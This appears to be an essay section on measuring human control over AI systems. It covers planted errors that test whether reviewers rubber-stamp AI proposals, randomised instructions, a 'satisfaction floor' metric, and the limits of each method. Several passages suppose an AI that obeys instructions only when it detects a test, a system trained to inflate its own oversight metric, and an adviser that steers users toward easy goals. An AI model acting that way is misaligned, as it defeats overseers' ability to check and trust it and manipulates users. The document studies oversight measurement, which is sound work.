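Many organisations rely on people to approve what an AI system proposes. Krueger suggests testing whether these people are just rubber-stamping by sending them examples they ought to flag. For instance, a hospital could add a few wrong diagnoses to those a doctor reviews and count how many the doctor rejects.

The test also needs some correct proposals, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. Dahl's M for the reviewer is then the probability that they object to a proposal with an error, minus the probability that they object to a correct one.

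This gives more information than the override rate that Boudreaux suggests looking at, as some hypothetical reviewers show:

| Reviewer | AI proposals with errors | Errors caught | Sound proposals rejected | Override rate | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5% | 90% | 2% | 6.4% | 0.88 |
| Careful, with a better AI | 0.5% | 90% | 2% | 2.4% | 0.88 |
| Rejects at random | 5% | 6.4% | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0 |
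| Approves everything | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The careful reviewer and the random one have the same override rate, although only the careful one uses judgement. When the AI improves, the careful reviewer's override rate falls by more than half, even though the reviewer is just as alert as before. A regulator who required a minimum override rate would therefore encourage reviewers to reject good proposals.

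Measuring how often reviewers miss errors takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches all 50 planted errors, the true miss rate could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 planted errors with no misses. The organisation also has to stop any planted errors the reviewer approves before they do harm.

The results apply only to errors like the planted ones. A commenter on Krueger's post expects such tests to catch many failures of oversight, but says they will focus on errors that people expect and can easily construct. An AI system could make mistakes that nobody has thought of, or that human reviewers lack the knowledge to recognise.

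The same commenter points out that oversight can fail after a reviewer notices a problem. The organisation might act too slowly, or not act because it fears legal liability. If reviewers catch 90% of errors but their managers act on only half of the objections, the organisation stops 45% of errors. A better test would follow each planted error until someone corrects it or the decision would have taken effect.

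Organisations would also have to repeat the test, because reviewers may get worse. Spatola warns that people who rely on AI can stop noticing obvious errors. Tamkin proposes measuring how much people's skills decay when they use AI assistants, and how easily they could take back control. He also wants to know how supervision changes with the speed, number and tasks of the agents. A company could plant the same errors while a person supervises one agent, then ten, then a hundred, and see when the person starts to miss them.

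### Changing instructions at random

Planted errors test whether people respond to what an AI does. We can also test whether the AI responds to people, by randomly choosing which instruction to send. A random choice can't depend on what the owner wants or on what the AI was going to do anyway, so if the results change with the instructions, the instructions must have caused the change.

Suppose the fund's owner sends random instructions for ten rounds. A manager that ignores them and picks projects at random would match six or more about 2% of the time, while the noisy manager would do so about 85% of the time. Ten rounds are usually enough to tell the two apart.

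Detecting weaker influence requires far more data. Suppose a human recommendation raises the chance that an AI system approves a loan from 50% to 55%. A researcher would need about 1,560 applications with the recommendation and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect with a standard test.

The researcher must also check that the results match the instructions, which the scrambled manager's never do.

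Random instructions have no effect on the manager who anticipates the owner's wishes, so we would have to vary those wishes to test the owner's influence. Researchers can approximate this by giving volunteers different goals and paying them if they succeed. But volunteers may not pursue an assigned goal as they would their own, and an AI that has learned a person's real preferences may respond to those instead.

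An AI system might also follow instructions only when it recognises that it is being tested. Tests that look like ordinary use reduce this risk, but they are also the most likely to affect real people. A company can safely randomise the colour scheme of a report, but randomising who gets a loan or medical treatment is much harder to justify, and nobody would let a researcher choose a country's defence policy at random.

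### The satisfaction floor

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a measure, the *satisfaction floor*, that requires only records of ordinary use. It is a lower bound on goal revelation, and therefore also on empowerment as long as the AI doesn't know the person's goal.

To calculate it, we first list N possible goals and divide the records into *windows*, such as individual conversations with a customer-service system. In each window, we note which goal the user was pursuing and which of the listed goals the outcome satisfied. We then need two averages:

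- P is the share of windows in which the user got what they were pursuing.
- K is the average number of listed goals that an outcome satisfies, whether or not the user was pursuing them.

If we picked a goal from the list at random, the outcome would satisfy it with probability K/N, which is the chance rate. Writing q for K/N, the floor is

P × log₂ (P / q) + (1 − P) × log₂ ((1 − P) / (1 − q))

The formula measures how far the users' success rate is from the chance rate. For example, suppose there are ten goals and the average outcome satisfies two of them, so q is 20%. If users succeed 80% of the time, the floor is

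0.8 × log₂ 4 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.25 = 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 bits

Identifying one of ten goals for certain would take log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The table shows the floor for other success rates:

| Users' success rate | Success rate by chance | Satisfaction floor |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 2.32 bits |
| 80% | 20% | 1.20 bits |
| 50% | 20% | 0.32 bits |
| 20% | 20% | 0 bits |
| 0% | 20% | 0.32 bits |

The floor for a 50% success rate is only about a quarter of the floor for 80%. The last row shows the same problem as the scrambled manager. A system that never gives users what they pursue has the same floor as one that gives it to them half the time, because the floor rises whether users do better or worse than chance. Anyone who reports the floor should therefore also report which of the two is the case.

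Unlike Heitzig and Potham's individual power, the floor doesn't require predicting how people would behave if they had other goals. It also allows one outcome to satisfy several goals, unlike the floor based on individual power. With 1,000 windows and a known chance rate, random error in an 80% success rate would put the floor between about 1.1 and 1.3 bits, precise enough to detect a large decline.

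The formula assumes that users pursue each goal on the list equally often, and it can be badly wrong when they don't. Suppose a customer-service system has ten possible outcomes but gives every customer a refund. If 90% of customers want a refund, the success rate is 90% and the chance rate is 10%, so the formula gives 2.54 bits. But goal revelation is zero, because the outcome doesn't depend on what the customer asks for. If we reweight the records so that each goal counts equally, the success rate falls to 10% and the floor falls to the correct value of zero.

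The estimate also requires a record of each user's goals. If users state their goals at the start, they may leave out any they assume the system can't help with. If an AI infers the goals afterwards, it may conclude that users wanted whatever they got. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues accept that the estimate can be no more accurate than these labels, and that it also depends on the list of goals and the length of the windows.

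Records of ordinary use also can't always show how people got what they wanted. In the fund, the obedient and anticipating managers both succeed 100% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so each scores 2 bits. An adviser that persuaded people to want something easy to get would also raise their success rate.

A company shouldn't train an AI system to raise its own satisfaction floor. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write that rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement, and they recommend using the floor only for monitoring. Even then, a company might choose convenient goals if its reputation depended on the result, so an independent body would ideally write the list of goals and check a sample of the labels.

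### What the methods cost and where they stop working

Ownership statistics are easier to obtain because governments and companies already collect them. People can hide assets behind trusts and shell companies, but auditors can look for them. Counting who belongs to a decisive coalition, as Moon and Boudreaux propose, is also fairly easy when an institution has written voting rules.

| Method | What it needs | How someone could distort it | Where it stops working |
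|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings statistics | Registers and accounts | Hide the real owner | When owners don't control what they own |
| Regression on past decisions | Many decisions, and what each group wanted | Keep unwelcome proposals off the agenda | When the groups nearly always agree |
| Planted errors | Examples with a known right answer | Use easy errors or warn the reviewers | When nobody agrees on the right answer |
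| Random instructions | Many similar decisions | Follow instructions only during tests | When decisions are rare or irreversible |
| Satisfaction floor | Records of users' goals and results | Choose easy goals or steer users towards them | When results take longer than the window |

The experiments work best in a single organisation that makes the same kind of decision many times, such as a bank reviewing loan applications. The satisfaction floor could cover a service with millions of users, because each conversation adds to the data. But it can't capture a goal such as never becoming dependent on the service, because no finite period of observation can confirm that someone has achieved it.

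To estimate control in a whole country, researchers mostly have to rely on past decisions. Gilens's data took years of surveys to produce, and researchers still disagree about what the data show. A government also makes some of its most important decisions only once, so there may be no similar decision to compare them with.

Influence over the long-run future of civilisation is the hardest to measure. There is only one history, so we can't give half of humanity an AI-run economy and compare the two halves after a century. The outcomes that matter may also arrive too late for anyone to act on a measurement of them. Christiano's flexible influence includes future choices based on preferences people don't have yet, which no survey can record.

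We also can't measure people's control over the whole economy by adding up measurements from individual companies. Suppose every company tests its reviewers and finds that they catch nearly all errors and can overrule the AI. Each company might still be unable to slow down or use less AI without losing customers to competitors. People would then score high in every company, even if nobody could change the direction of the economy.
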